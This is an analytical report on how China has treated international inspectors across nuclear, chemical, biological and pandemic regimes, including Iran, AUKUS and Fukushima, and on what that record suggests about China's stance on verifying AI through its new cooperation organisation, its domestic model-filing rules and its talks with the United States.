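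China's ambassador to the IAEA, Li Song, condemned both campaigns. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Li Song Under the Agenda Item 5(d)*, Li (2026) also cited IAEA director general Rafael Grossi's remark that the agency saw no structured nuclear weapons programme in Iran. Li credited that conclusion to years of safeguards there. So China values the inspectors' findings, at least when they help Iran, and it wants inspections to resume in full.

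China opposes using the Board to put pressure on Iran. In *H.E. Ambassador Li Song's Statement under the agenda item 5(f) on Iran*, Li (2026) argued that resolutions only escalate tensions and that referral to the Security Council "offers no way out". Inspectors depend on the host's cooperation, and in China's view threats and sanctions make the host less willing to cooperate. Li wanted the Board to support talks between Iran and the secretariat, the agency's permanent staff. Li pointed out that the June 2025 attacks came just after a Board resolution against Iran, and called the attacks the fundamental reason inspections had not returned to normal.

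The attacks did harm. Declaring a plant to inspectors confirms where it is, so governments have a reason to declare less if other countries then bomb declared plants. But the timing does not prove that the resolution led to the attacks, and Iran had already stopped applying its Additional Protocol in 2021. Li's argument also offers no way to deal with a host that keeps refusing access. Without resolutions, sanctions or referral, the Board could only try to persuade it.

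China has lost votes on Iran at the IAEA. In June 2026, only Russia and Niger joined it in opposing a resolution, according to Xinhua's *Political confrontation cannot solve Iranian nuclear issue* (2026). In September the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council for breaching its non-proliferation obligations, for the first time in 20 years. Global Times' *China opposes US-pushed IAEA resolution on Iran, calls for return to dialogue* (2026) lists the same three votes against and eight abstentions among the 34 members eligible to vote.

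In February 2006 China voted to report Iran to the Security Council, and by 2010 it had backed four rounds of UN sanctions on the country. Its present opposition to referral is therefore a policy it adopted later, as its relations with Washington worsened, not a fixed principle about how inspection should work.

In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany used a clause in resolution 2231 to restore earlier UN sanctions on Iran. Li (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Li Song under the agenda item 6(f)*, accused them of undermining a deal on inspections that Grossi and Iran had just reached in Cairo. China treats the resolution as expired. According to Xinhua, its deputy UN ambassador, Sun Lei, said on 23 October 2026 that the Security Council and the IAEA should therefore stop considering the Iranian nuclear issue and that Grossi should stop submitting the related reports. Inspectors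 would still have the right to work in Iran under its safeguards agreement, but other governments would hear less about what they found.

China Daily's *China calls on IAEA to back peaceful nuclear cooperation, diplomacy on Iran* (2026) reports that Sun added that Iran should keep its promise not to develop nuclear weapons. But China also takes joint positions with Iran, whose conduct the Board is judging. In November, China, Iran and Russia issued a declaration to the Board calling dialogue "the only viable and practical path", according to Sputnik's *Russia, China, Iran Call Dialogue Only Way to Resolve Situation* (2026).

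### Australia's submarines and who sets the terms

In September 2021 the United States and Britain agreed to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines, under a partnership called AUKUS. The reactors will run on weapons-grade uranium. Australia has no nuclear weapons, so this fuel would normally be under safeguards, but Article 14 of the standard safeguards agreement lets a state take material out of safeguards for a military use that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not ban, such as powering a submarine. The state must agree an arrangement with the IAEA first and tell the agency the total quantity and composition of the material, but it need not reveal military secrets.

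No state has used Article 14. A dishonest government could use it to claim uranium for submarines and put the uranium into bombs, so the terms of the first arrangement matter to everyone.

The *Working Paper on Nuclear Submarine Cooperation* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) argues that the IAEA cannot effectively monitor fuel inside a naval reactor and that other countries may follow Australia's example. It also says the secretariat has no authority to interpret Article 14. China wants all IAEA members to settle the terms by consensus, and says the secretariat must not negotiate with the three countries "arbitrarily". In 2021, the ministry proposed a special committee, open to every member, to study the question. In 2023, Li accused the three governments of trying to "coerce" the secretariat into endorsing their plan, according to China Daily (2023).

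China has also lobbied the agency's leadership. During Grossi's first official visit to China in 2023, the foreign minister, Qin Gang, raised the submarines and the Fukushima water and urged the agency to be objective and fair, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

The AUKUS governments reply that the treaty's drafters foresaw naval reactors and wrote Article 14 for them. *Transfer of the nuclear materials in the context of AUKUS* (Australian Embassy, Vienna, 2026) argues that the IAEA's statute lets the agency negotiate with a member directly and in confidence. The governments promise that the finished arrangement will go to the Board for "appropriate action". In *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners*, Kitsell (2025) warned that China's process would undermine every state's right to confidential talks with the agency.

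"Appropriate action" is vague, and China has some reason to worry about it. The *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the People's Republic of China* (2025) summarises a workshop that China held in Vienna, where some participants objected to a change in the IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms. The glossary used to say that such an arrangement would go to the Board for "prior approval", but the 2022 edition says only that the Board will receive a report. The glossary has no legal force, but the change suggests a smaller role for member states.

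The technical concern is also sound, because inspectors cannot visit a submarine on patrol. One suggestion at the workshop was an information barrier, a kind of device that Chinese weapons scientists have built for checking warheads.

China's claim about procedure is weaker. Its working paper says that all the member states have always negotiated safeguards agreements. That fairly describes how they wrote the standard texts, including the Additional Protocol, but each country then negotiates its own agreement with the agency, as China did in the 1980s.

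Requiring consensus would also let China alone hold up Australia's arrangement indefinitely, whereas on the Board a majority can outvote it, as happened over Iran. The working paper says the submarine project should not begin until all the members agree.

### Fukushima: taking its own samples

Japan asked the IAEA to review its plan to release radioactive water from the wrecked Fukushima reactors into the Pacific. The plant's operator filters the water, which removes most radioactive substances but not tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and then dilutes it with seawater. The IAEA reviewed the plan as part of its nuclear safety work, which is separate from safeguards, and concluded in July 2023 that the plan met international safety standards.

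China rejected the review the same day. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the IAEA's Releasing of a Comprehensive Report* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained that the agency's mandate was too narrow. It said the IAEA had not asked whether releasing the water was justified, assessed how well the filters would work over decades or confirmed that Japan's data were accurate. Liu Senlin, a Chinese scientist who took part in the review, said the agency had released the report hastily and without enough consultation, according to China Daily (2023).

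The point about the mandate was fair, and Grossi had said that the report neither recommended nor endorsed Japan's policy. But the agency had already checked Japan's figures by having laboratories in several countries test samples of the treated water, though none of the laboratories was Chinese.

Japan began the release on 24 August 2023, and China banned all Japanese seafood. The ban gave China leverage, because it had been buying more than a fifth of Japan's seafood exports. On 20 September 2024 the two governments announced terms:

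- Japan would welcome long-term international monitoring within the IAEA's framework, at the important stages of the release.
- China and other interested countries could take part, with independent sampling and comparisons between laboratories.
- Once this was under way, China would start to adjust its ban on the basis of scientific evidence and gradually resume imports.

China and Japan gave different accounts of their agreement on the Fukushima water discharge. *China and Japan Reach Agreement on Ocean Discharge of Fukushima Nuclear-Contaminated Water* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) describes an agreement to establish a new monitoring arrangement. *Shared Recognition between Japan and China* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) describes "additional measures" within the IAEA's existing monitoring. China could therefore present the terms as a new check on Japan, while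 Japan could present them as an extension of checks already under way.

Chinese scientists helped collect seawater near the plant in February 2025. Later that year, experts from China, South Korea, Russia and Switzerland took diluted water from inside the plant before its release, according to IAEA (2025). China could not sample entirely on its own terms, however. The participating laboratories all belong to an IAEA network, and the work followed "agreed parameters set by the IAEA", as Grossi put it in IAEA (2025).

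Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA confirms Fukushima water safety* reports that measurements by laboratories in China and elsewhere were consistent with the 2023 conclusions of the IAEA review that China had rejected. In another round of measurements, ten institutions tested the same seawater and flounder, and almost all their results agreed, according to 日本時事新聞's *処理水放出後の海水と魚、6か国とIAEAの分析値がほぼ一致 ロシアの1機関はトリチウムで外れ値* (2026). The outlier was a tritium reading from a Russian laboratory.

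China partly lifted its ban on Japanese seafood in June 2025. Its customs agency said samples from long-term monitoring had "not shown abnormalities" (Fortune, 2025). Shipments restarted in early November, but China stopped them again about two weeks later. Chinese officials told Japan they needed to monitor the water further (The Jakarta Post, *China to suspend imports of Japanese seafood amid diplomatic dispute*, 2025). China's foreign ministry said Japan had failed to supply promised technical documents (Zhao, *China halts imports of Japanese aquatic products, citing safety concerns*, 2025).

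Neither explanation is convincing on its own. Earlier that month, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had suggested that Japan could intervene militarily in a crisis over Taiwan. ChinaFile's *Is There An Off-Ramp for China and Japan?* (2026) lists the new ban among China's responses. Joint sampling had settled most of the argument about the water, but China still used the issue again when relations worsened.

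### Stricter terms abroad than at home

China's demands go beyond these disputes. In May 2026 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called on Israel to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and place all its nuclear facilities under safeguards. Ambassador Shen Jian asked for stronger verification in Japan, saying that it produces more sensitive nuclear material than it uses (*Statement by Amb. SHEN Jian of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). The table compares such demands with China's own practice.

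| Subject | What China asks of others | What China does itself |
|---|---|---|
| Taking material out of safeguards | Australia should wait for all IAEA members to agree | May withdraw material by notifying the IAEA, without giving a reason |
| Civil plutonium | Closer checks on Japan | Has not declared its stock since the figure for 2016 |
| Choice of plants | Israel should open all of them | Lists 30 civil plants, two of them under safeguards |
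| Raw evidence | Samples from inside the Fukushima plant | Gave the WHO's experts mostly summaries of early COVID-19 cases |

China's status as a nuclear-weapon state explains much of the contrast, but China had pledged to publish its plutonium figures on the same terms as Japan, so that status does not excuse their absence.

Nuclear status is also irrelevant to the last row. China complained that nobody had confirmed the host's data in the Fukushima water review. The same complaint applies at least as strongly to Wuhan, though the political stakes were much higher there.

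### Principle or partisanship

China wants the Board to leave Iran to Grossi's secretariat, but it wants member states, not the secretariat, to decide on Australia's arrangement. Requiring consensus would serve both positions, since it would have blocked the resolutions against Iran and would let China block Australia's arrangement. China seems to want an inspectorate whose staff collect evidence within a narrow mandate and whose members interpret the rules together, with no majority able to overrule China.

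China also wants its own scientists to handle the evidence where it can arrange this. Distrust of rivals' intelligence was prominent in the test ban talks but plays little part when other countries are inspected. In the statements on Iran quoted above, Li objected to pressure and force but not to the use of intelligence.

A simpler explanation is that China supports scrutiny of its rivals and shields its partners. That accounts well for the return of the seafood ban, the joint declarations with Iran and the change since 2006. It also fits China's 2021 claim, in the AUKUS dispute, that Article 14 was generally understood to cover naval fuel that a country makes itself, not fuel it receives from others. The article does not make that distinction. Under China's reading, Australia could not use Article 14, but Brazil, a friendlier country that is developing its own nuclear submarine, could.

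Partisanship explains only part of China's behavior. Chinese laboratories reported results that helped Japan, although a false result would have been easy to spot next to those of other laboratories. China also sought limits on inspectors in the test ban and biological weapons talks, where the rules would have applied to China itself. Its preference for consensus and narrow mandates therefore seems real, but how hard it presses for them depends a great deal on who is being inspected. In talks on AI, China would be among the countries inspected, so it would have strong reason to press hard.

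## What the cases share, where they differ and how scholars explain them

China has treated inspectors differently from one regime to the next, so no single label such as "cooperative" or "evasive" fits. The table compares eight cases using the four questions from the opening section, with the United States as the rival in the fourth, and shows how long China took to join each regime after it opened.

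| Case | Delay before China entered | Who chooses the site | What is exempt | Who can trigger a visit | Same duty for the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | 27 years for the IAEA, 24 for the Non-Proliferation Treaty | The IAEA, from China's list | Military sites and unlisted civil plants | The IAEA | Same kind of agreement, but it lists all its civil plants |
| Additional Protocol | Under 2 years to sign, 5 to take effect | Nobody; no visits | Most purely domestic work | Nobody | No; it accepts visits, with a security exemption |
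| Plutonium declarations | None | Nobody; no visits | Military plutonium | Nobody | Yes; it still files, while China's last figure was for 2016 |
| Test ban | None to sign; unratified after 30 years | The state that requests the inspection | Restricted sites, up to 50 sq km in total | Any member with 30 of 51 Council votes, once the treaty is in force | Yes; it has also signed but not ratified |
| Chemical weapons | None | The OPCW, among declared plants; the accuser, in a challenge inspection | No whole site | The OPCW; or any member, unless 31 of 41 Council members vote to stop it | Yes, though US law lets the president refuse |
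| Biological weapons | 12 years | Nobody; no inspectors | Everything | The UN Security Council, where China has a veto | Yes |
| COVID-19 inquiry in Wuhan | Not a treaty | China and the WHO, by negotiation | Individual patient records, laboratory audits | Nobody without China's consent | No equivalent inquiry |
| China's nuclear arsenal | Never entered a treaty limiting it | Nobody | Everything | Nobody | It accepted Russian inspections until 2020 |

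### Patterns and exceptions

China was quicker to join regimes it helped negotiate than those designed without it. It took 24 years to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it signed the chemical weapons and test ban treaties as soon as they opened for signature. Some of the early delay was outside Beijing's control, since Taiwan's government held China's seat at the IAEA until the end of 1971. Helping to negotiate a treaty has not guaranteed full membership, however. China spent more than two years negotiating the test ban treaty but still has not ratified it, thirty years after signing.

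Binding duties have lasted better than voluntary ones. OPCW inspectors have kept visiting Chinese plants through repeated disputes with Washington, while China stopped making its voluntary plutonium declarations without explanation. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, described similar behaviour in the 1990s. China stopped reporting its arms trade to a voluntary UN register because the United States had listed its military exports to Taiwan there. When relations with Washington worsened, as after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, China cut port visits and officer exchanges first.

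In *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, Gallagher (2019) reports a consensus among Chinese security experts that verification is an "integral part" of arms control treaties. But China may refuse the same check if another country proposes it as a stand-alone gesture of openness. China's yearly biological reports are an exception, since it has kept filing them voluntarily, but they are a small concession because nobody checks them.

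Inspectors also get less access the closer they come to weapons China relies on. They can enter more than a thousand chemical plants in principle, two civil nuclear plants in practice and no missile bases. The test ban is a partial exception, because China agreed to a text that would let inspectors search its nuclear test site. Wuhan is also an exception, because China withheld records there even though they were civilian.

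China gave inspectors the most access under a treaty that put the same duties on the United States. That is only one case, and equal duties did not persuade China in the biological weapons talks, where it resisted compulsory visits that would have applied to all parties. Under the Additional Protocol, China accepted fewer obligations than the United States did.

### New beliefs, new tactics or concern for status

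In the 1990s the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston asked whether China's leaders had come to believe that arms control could make China safer (learning) or were pursuing the same competitive aims with different tactics (adaptation). In *Social States*, he later examined three social processes that can lead a government to cooperate against its material interests: mimicking (copying what other members of an institution do), social influence (seeking approval and avoiding shame) and persuasion (acquiring new beliefs).

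China's first arms-control white paper looks like a case of mimicking, with some social pressure. In August 1995 a regional security forum encouraged its members to publish yearly defence statements, as several of China's neighbours already did. China published its paper about three months later. Gill and Medeiros found that it mostly repeated public information.

Social influence explains China's signing of the test ban better than it explains any other case. After France finished testing in January 1996, China was the only country still setting off nuclear explosions. Three Central Asian neighbours had protested about possible contamination from the Lop Nor test site. Gill and Medeiros describe a split inside the Chinese government. Military officers and weapons scientists argued that China was "not technically ready" to sign, while the Foreign Ministry argued that China's image as a responsible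 great power was at stake. The leadership sided with the ministry, but the weapons scientists got more tests first. China carried out six in the 25 months before it stopped, about twice its usual rate.

*Coercive Engagement* argues, less flatteringly, that the United States and its allies held China to commitments it had already made in public. China had called for nuclear disarmament for decades, so refusing to sign would have looked hypocritical. This "rhetorical entrapment" could work without changing Chinese leaders' beliefs. The paper says Washington succeeded without threats or payments, but shame was probably not the only pressure on China. Japan suspended grant aid after a Chinese nuclear test in May 1995, and the two countries began negotiating new loans of about $5.3 billion after China signed.

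Concern about isolation also fits China's failure to ratify. Refusing to sign in 1996 would have left China almost alone among the nuclear powers, but now it can delay ratification alongside the United States. The same reasoning applies to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Olson's *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought* (2012) lists China's refusal to sign it among the cases that might disprove Johnston's theory, but China was not isolated, because the United States and Russia also stayed out.

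The plutonium declarations are much harder to explain this way. China is now the only participant that does not file them, and being the only one has not led it to resume filing.

There is less evidence that China learned new beliefs. Gill and Medeiros found that officials justified signing the test ban as serving China's national interest, not as contributing to shared security. Gallagher rejects the idea that progress came when Chinese experts learned to think like Americans. She argues that China cooperated when its leaders believed other nuclear powers were moving towards Chinese ideas, such as promises about behaviour and limits on how states use weapons. Her account fits the chemical weapons treaty, which bans the weapons for everyone, but it does not explain why China resisted compulsory visits under the equally universal ban on biological weapons.

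Adaptation fits most of the bargaining, including China's changing terms for joining nuclear reductions. In the early 1980s China said it would consider talks once the United States and the Soviet Union had halved their arsenals, according to Gill and Medeiros. By 1988 it was asking for "drastic" or "substantial" cuts. Washington and Moscow have since cut far more than half, and China still refuses to join. But a theory of tactical adjustment can fit almost anything China does, so the fit is weak evidence for it.

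### American pressure and rewards

Medeiros (2002) argues in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* that American diplomacy did the most to change China's nuclear and missile exports. His later book, *Reluctant Restraint*, also emphasizes American influence. The United States offered reactor technology and satellite launches, threatened sanctions and raised the subject at nearly every summit. The results depended on whether China accepted a given rule, whether it could control its own companies and how much it valued customers such as Iran and Pakistan.

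These conditions explain why pressure worked better on nuclear exports than on missiles. By the 1990s China accepted that countries should not spread nuclear weapons, and its nuclear industry was small and centralised. It saw no comparable rule against selling missiles, and its aerospace companies were harder to control and needed the money.

Iran is the best case for Medeiros's argument. In 1997 China promised the United States in writing that it would start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed it to sell Iran civil nuclear technology under safeguards. It dropped plans for a plant to make uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich, and agreed not to supply two power reactors. These concessions allowed President Clinton to bring the dormant 1985 nuclear trade agreement into effect. Several Chinese officials told Gill and Medeiros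 that better relations with Washington mattered more to their leaders than American reactors did.

American pressure is a good explanation for what China stopped selling but a poor one for what it opened to inspection. Ending those sales did not bring foreign inspectors into Chinese plants. Medeiros classes China's decisions to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the chemical weapons treaty as ones that American policy did not influence, and a table summarising American influence omits the test ban. The closest link between American pressure and inspection is IAEA membership, which American negotiators treated as a condition for nuclear trade in the early 1980s. Medeiros thinks this probably led China to decide to join sooner.

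Medeiros also found a drawback to this approach. Chinese officials came to see many of their promises to Washington as political bargains that depended on good relations, and American missile defence plans turned them against further arms control. China again tied arms control to wider relations in 2024, when it suspended nuclear talks over arms sales to Taiwan.

### Military risk, trade and expertise

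In *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, Wu (2025), a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, explains China's attitude towards arms control mainly by its military weakness. Wu traces that attitude back to American nuclear threats during the Korean War and to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States tried to get China to join before it had tested a bomb. Chinese leaders concluded that the superpowers had finished their own tests and then written rules for everyone else. They have since treated arms control mainly as something that could hold back China's forces, and have put secrecy and military development ahead of reassuring rivals.

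Military risk explains China's closed arsenal better than any rival theory does, and it helps explain the narrow Additional Protocol. It does not easily explain why China signed the test ban, because Wu himself says the treaty locked China's nuclear weapons programme at a low technical level. Gill and Medeiros suggest a partial explanation. China later said it had mastered neutron bombs and smaller warheads in the 1970s and 1980s, so stopping tests may have held it back less than foreign experts assumed. Military risk also explains little about Wuhan, where most of the disputed records had no obvious military value.

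Trade better explains China's first safeguards agreement, its work with the IAEA on the HTR-PM reactor and, in part, its decision to join the chemical weapons treaty. It explains little about the test ban, apart from Japanese aid, or about the plutonium declarations.

Commercial motives can also work against restraint. In the 1980s, Chinese missile academies short of government funds designed missiles for export. Gill and Medeiros cite an account in which officials at Polytechnologies, an arms-trading company, told the Foreign Ministry that earning money for China's modernisation should come before diplomacy. Trade encourages openness mainly when a foreign supplier or customer insists on it.

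Another explanation is that China gained more arms-control specialists. The Foreign Ministry created an arms-control department in autumn 1997 and expanded it while the rest of the bureaucracy was shrinking. Medeiros describes how meetings with American experts helped build a community of Chinese specialists who could negotiate agreements and write export rules. The growth of this community best explains how China manages its many chemical inspections.

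Expertise is a weak explanation for China's decisions to join, because the department opened a year after China signed the test ban and several months after it ratified the chemical weapons treaty. Some of the department's future staff, however, had already worked on both treaties. Expertise also does not ensure openness. China has far more specialists now than when it filed its first plutonium declaration, and skilled diplomats can find better ways to limit inspectors.

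### The chemical treaty and the test ban as tests

China joined the chemical weapons treaty in full but signed the test ban without ratifying it, and no single explanation accounts for both.

China joined the chemical treaty mostly because it gave up little by renouncing a defunct weapons programme and because membership benefited its exporters. Medeiros notes that Japan's wartime use of chemical weapons had also led Chinese leaders to support a ban long before Washington pressed them about exports. China's acceptance of challenge inspections is harder to explain. A member could allege that China was hiding chemical weapons at a missile base or a nuclear laboratory and demand entry, a risk that a government concerned only with secrecy would never have taken. China may have relied on managed access to protect its secrets, or guessed that no member would request an inspection.

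China's signing of the test ban needs a different explanation from its failure to ratify it. China signed despite the military disadvantages because it feared isolation. Once it had signed and stopped testing, most of the criticism ended, and American inaction removed much of the pressure to ratify. Military caution could then prevail with little diplomatic harm.

A combined account fits both cases reasonably well. China joins a regime when staying out would isolate it or hurt its trade, and it limits access according to what inspectors might expose. Because this account is based on the same cases it explains, it would need to predict a new one before it deserved much confidence.

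### A small sample from an unusual decade

There are only eight cases, and they influenced one another. The *Yinhe* affair shaped China's demands in the test ban talks. One diplomat, Sha Zukang, led China's negotiators in those talks and then ran the new arms control department. He had also dealt with the Americans before the *Yinhe* affair, according to one of them. Treating the cases as independent would therefore overstate the evidence for a pattern.

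China also made many of its decisions to join within a few years. Between 1992 and 1998 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, signed and ratified the chemical weapons treaty, signed the test ban and the Additional Protocol, and agreed to publish plutonium figures. Gill and Medeiros link the most constructive changes to Beijing's campaign to end its isolation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. China needed foreign technology and goodwill more then than it does now, so a theory based on that decade may really describe how an isolated government repairs its reputation.

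Evidence from insiders has similar limits. Olson notes that Johnston relied largely on anonymous interviews from 1996 to 2001. Medeiros interviewed more than 40 Chinese officials and scholars and more than 30 Americans, but acknowledges that such accounts can be self-serving. Foreign Ministry officials, for example, had reason to emphasize the arguments their ministry had won. Medeiros also acknowledges that several causes may have produced the same decision. Much of this research also concerns exports or treaty signatures, so its findings do not necessarily apply to inspection.

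### Arms control under Xi Jinping

Chinese experts have grown more suspicious of arms control since Xi became China's leader in November 2012. *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control* (Hiim and Trøan, 2021) reviews a decade of their writing. Many saw American proposals as a trap to preserve US nuclear superiority. A 2013 military textbook called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. The experts were already sceptical under President Obama and became more so under President Trump. Published views may not reflect private ones, especially in China, but these match the government's refusal to discuss limits on its arsenal.

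China has also become more willing to resist in public. Meier and Staack (2022) report in *Engaging China on Multilateral Arms Control* that at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in August 2022, China opposed stronger commitments to nuclear transparency and blocked calls for a moratorium on producing material for weapons. They conclude that China significantly shaped the conference's agenda.

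China's growing arsenal complicates one of the older explanations. Gallagher argued in 2019 that Chinese strategists saw only a narrow use for nuclear weapons, which helped explain why China had not greatly expanded its arsenal. The arsenal has nearly doubled since 2020. Either those beliefs changed or they had restrained China less than they seemed to.

China's fear of isolation may also have weakened. In 2021, Hiim and Trøan still thought this fear gave other countries useful influence over China, and suggested that China would find it harder to ignore talks among all five permanent members of the Security Council than a demand from the United States alone. But China has since voted almost alone at the IAEA against resolutions on Iran. Those votes concerned another country's inspections, so they show only that China will sometimes accept isolation to protect a partner or a principle.

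American pressure looks less promising than it did in the 1990s. China no longer needs American reactors, and Wu argues that threats and public shaming reinforce the belief that arms control is a weapon against China. Wu wants Washington to show restraint in its own forces and Beijing to learn that avoiding nuclear war is a shared interest. This implies that the learning Johnston looked for is still incomplete, at least on nuclear weapons. But Rust points to Wu's suggestion that China might be close to a "new era" of more active work on reducing nuclear risks.

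Under Xi, China has continued to treat binding and voluntary duties differently. It still accepts chemical inspections but has stopped making its plutonium declarations. China also joined the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020, a year after Trump announced that the United States would not ratify it. This let China present itself as the more responsible power, but the treaty relies on national reports and has no inspectors. No new global treaty with inspections as intrusive as those of the chemical weapons treaty or the test ban has opened for signature since 1996, so Xi's government has never had to decide whether to join one.

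## What China has said and agreed about checking AI

China has called for international rules on AI since 2023 and has founded an organisation in Shanghai to work on them. It does not appear to have offered to let foreign inspectors into its AI companies or data centres. It has not formally refused either, because the question has not yet come up in treaty talks.

### Official texts from 2023 to 2026

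In the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, China backed UN discussions "to establish an international institution to govern AI" (quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026). China also proposed testing AI systems according to their risk, and asked developers to build AI that people can review, monitor and trace. But it did not propose that the new institution do the testing, or that countries be able to check each other's results.

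In its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, China called for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". It wanted governments to build a system for testing AI risks and to share information about threats. China again did not specify who would run the tests, and the plan gave no government a right to examine another's models.

Xi warned about losing control of AI in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, and called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". Monitoring could in principle include foreign inspectors. But Xi did not say in that passage who would monitor whom, and governments normally run the other measures at home. Safety was one of the speech's four themes, along with open innovation, exchange between civilisations and better global governance, according to *Working together to advance AI for the positive,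 for good*.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Its researchers wrote the strict draft agreement described in the opening section, so it has good reason to look for signs that China would accept inspection. MIRI collected strong warnings about AI from Chinese leaders and diplomats. In 2023, for example, China's UN ambassador wanted humanity to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". But the collection contains no Chinese offer to admit inspectors, and MIRI is unlikely to have left one out.

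Chinese authorities released AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun described it as an updated classification of AI risks, with recommendations on technical countermeasures and governance, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Guo's summary did not mention checks by other countries. Guo was answering a question about American technology leaders who wanted to slow AI down, and stressed safeguards without endorsing a slowdown.

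Chinese officials regularly call the UN the "main channel" for governing AI. One did so in June at the launch of a white paper, according to China Daily's *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (2026). This commits China to very little for now. The UN has set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments, which first met in July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, points out that neither can produce binding rules and that nobody at the UN is discussing an AI treaty.

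### An AI organisation without inspectors

The World AI Cooperation Organization is the institution that China has built. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) names Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan among the signatories. The United States did not sign. The organisation promises to follow the purposes of the UN Charter but is independent of the UN.

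Magliveras went through the agreement article by article. Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI and gives it these functions:

- matching countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it
- helping members build up their AI skills and capacity
- coordinating national strategies, rules and technical standards
- encouraging joint research and open-source software
- promoting global governance of AI and working with other international bodies.

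None of these involves collecting declarations from members, visiting their data centres or investigating a complaint. The organisation has a Council, where members take decisions, and a Secretariat. The IAEA also began with a mission to spread a technology, but its founding statute of 1957 provided for inspectors, which gave its members a legal basis for developing inspections.

China has reassured possible members that joining will leave them free to develop AI. Three days after the signing, Xinhua reported that the organisation was a platform for exchange and would not place "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development. That wording allows constraints that members consider necessary, but none of the organisation's three priorities suggests any. The priorities are building capacity in developing countries, practical cooperation between industries, and support for the UN.

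The Council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members make a quorum. With 38 members, the number of founders that Guo gave in November, 26 would make a quorum and 18 of them could pass a decision. So China has accepted that other members could outvote it, although it insists on consensus among IAEA members over Australia's submarines. China risks less in this organisation, which has no power to enter a Chinese building.

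The Council could expand the organisation's work. It can create subsidiary bodies, such as a committee to compare members' methods for testing models, and Magliveras thinks it could adopt binding principles without a new treaty. A right to enter data centres would probably need an amendment or a separate agreement, since no country accepted such a right by joining. The organisation's funding rules would also need review, because they let it take money from companies and individuals with the Council's approval. That may be fine for training courses but would be a conflict of interest for an inspectorate.

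China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, less than four months after the signing. Its one-sentence decision attaches no reservations. Xinhua reported that China was the first country to ratify. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. The same legislature has still not approved the test ban treaty after thirty years. China can ratify quickly when it leads an organisation and the agreement requires little of it.

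### What the Chinese state can already check

Chinese regulators have considerable power over AI companies at home. Since August 2023, any company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to assess the service's safety and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 such services.

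The company has to test its own model first, and China's cybersecurity standards committee published detailed instructions for this in February 2024. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, many of which concern politics, discrimination, or commercial and personal rights. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. Regulators run their own tests before they register a service.

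Regulators can also carry out inspections. Article 19 of the 2023 rules requires companies to explain the source, size and labelling of their training data and how their algorithms work, and to provide technical help. A foreign inspector auditing a training run would want much of the same information.

The information goes to Chinese officials, who must keep state and commercial secrets confidential, so this does not amount to foreign access. No other government can check what those officials find. At a nuclear plant under safeguards, IAEA inspectors would check the accounts for themselves, but China has no equivalent outside check for AI.

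The filing system also has gaps that would matter to an inspector. It covers services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company does not have to file a powerful model that it trains only for its own use. Testing a model's answers to sensitive questions also does not show whether its developer kept to a limit on computing power.

Chinese institutes test AI models for some of the dangers that worry other governments. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. They found that its main job was to represent China abroad and that it did not appear set up to test models itself. Several of its members do test models, including the Shanghai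 AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They test for risks ranging from harm to China's national image to helping someone make dangerous chemicals, though the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear.

The domestic system would still be useful if China ever agreed to inspection. China's permit offices for chemical plants became the basis for its declarations to the OPCW, and its AI regulators already know which companies offer large models and what they have filed. But the confidentiality rules could give China a legal reason to withhold records, as privacy law did when the WHO's experts wanted patient data from Wuhan.

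### Talks with the United States

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Six months later, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not say how either country could check this, which would mean examining the other's nuclear command system, among the most secret things either has. Other countries have to take the statement on trust, as they do China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

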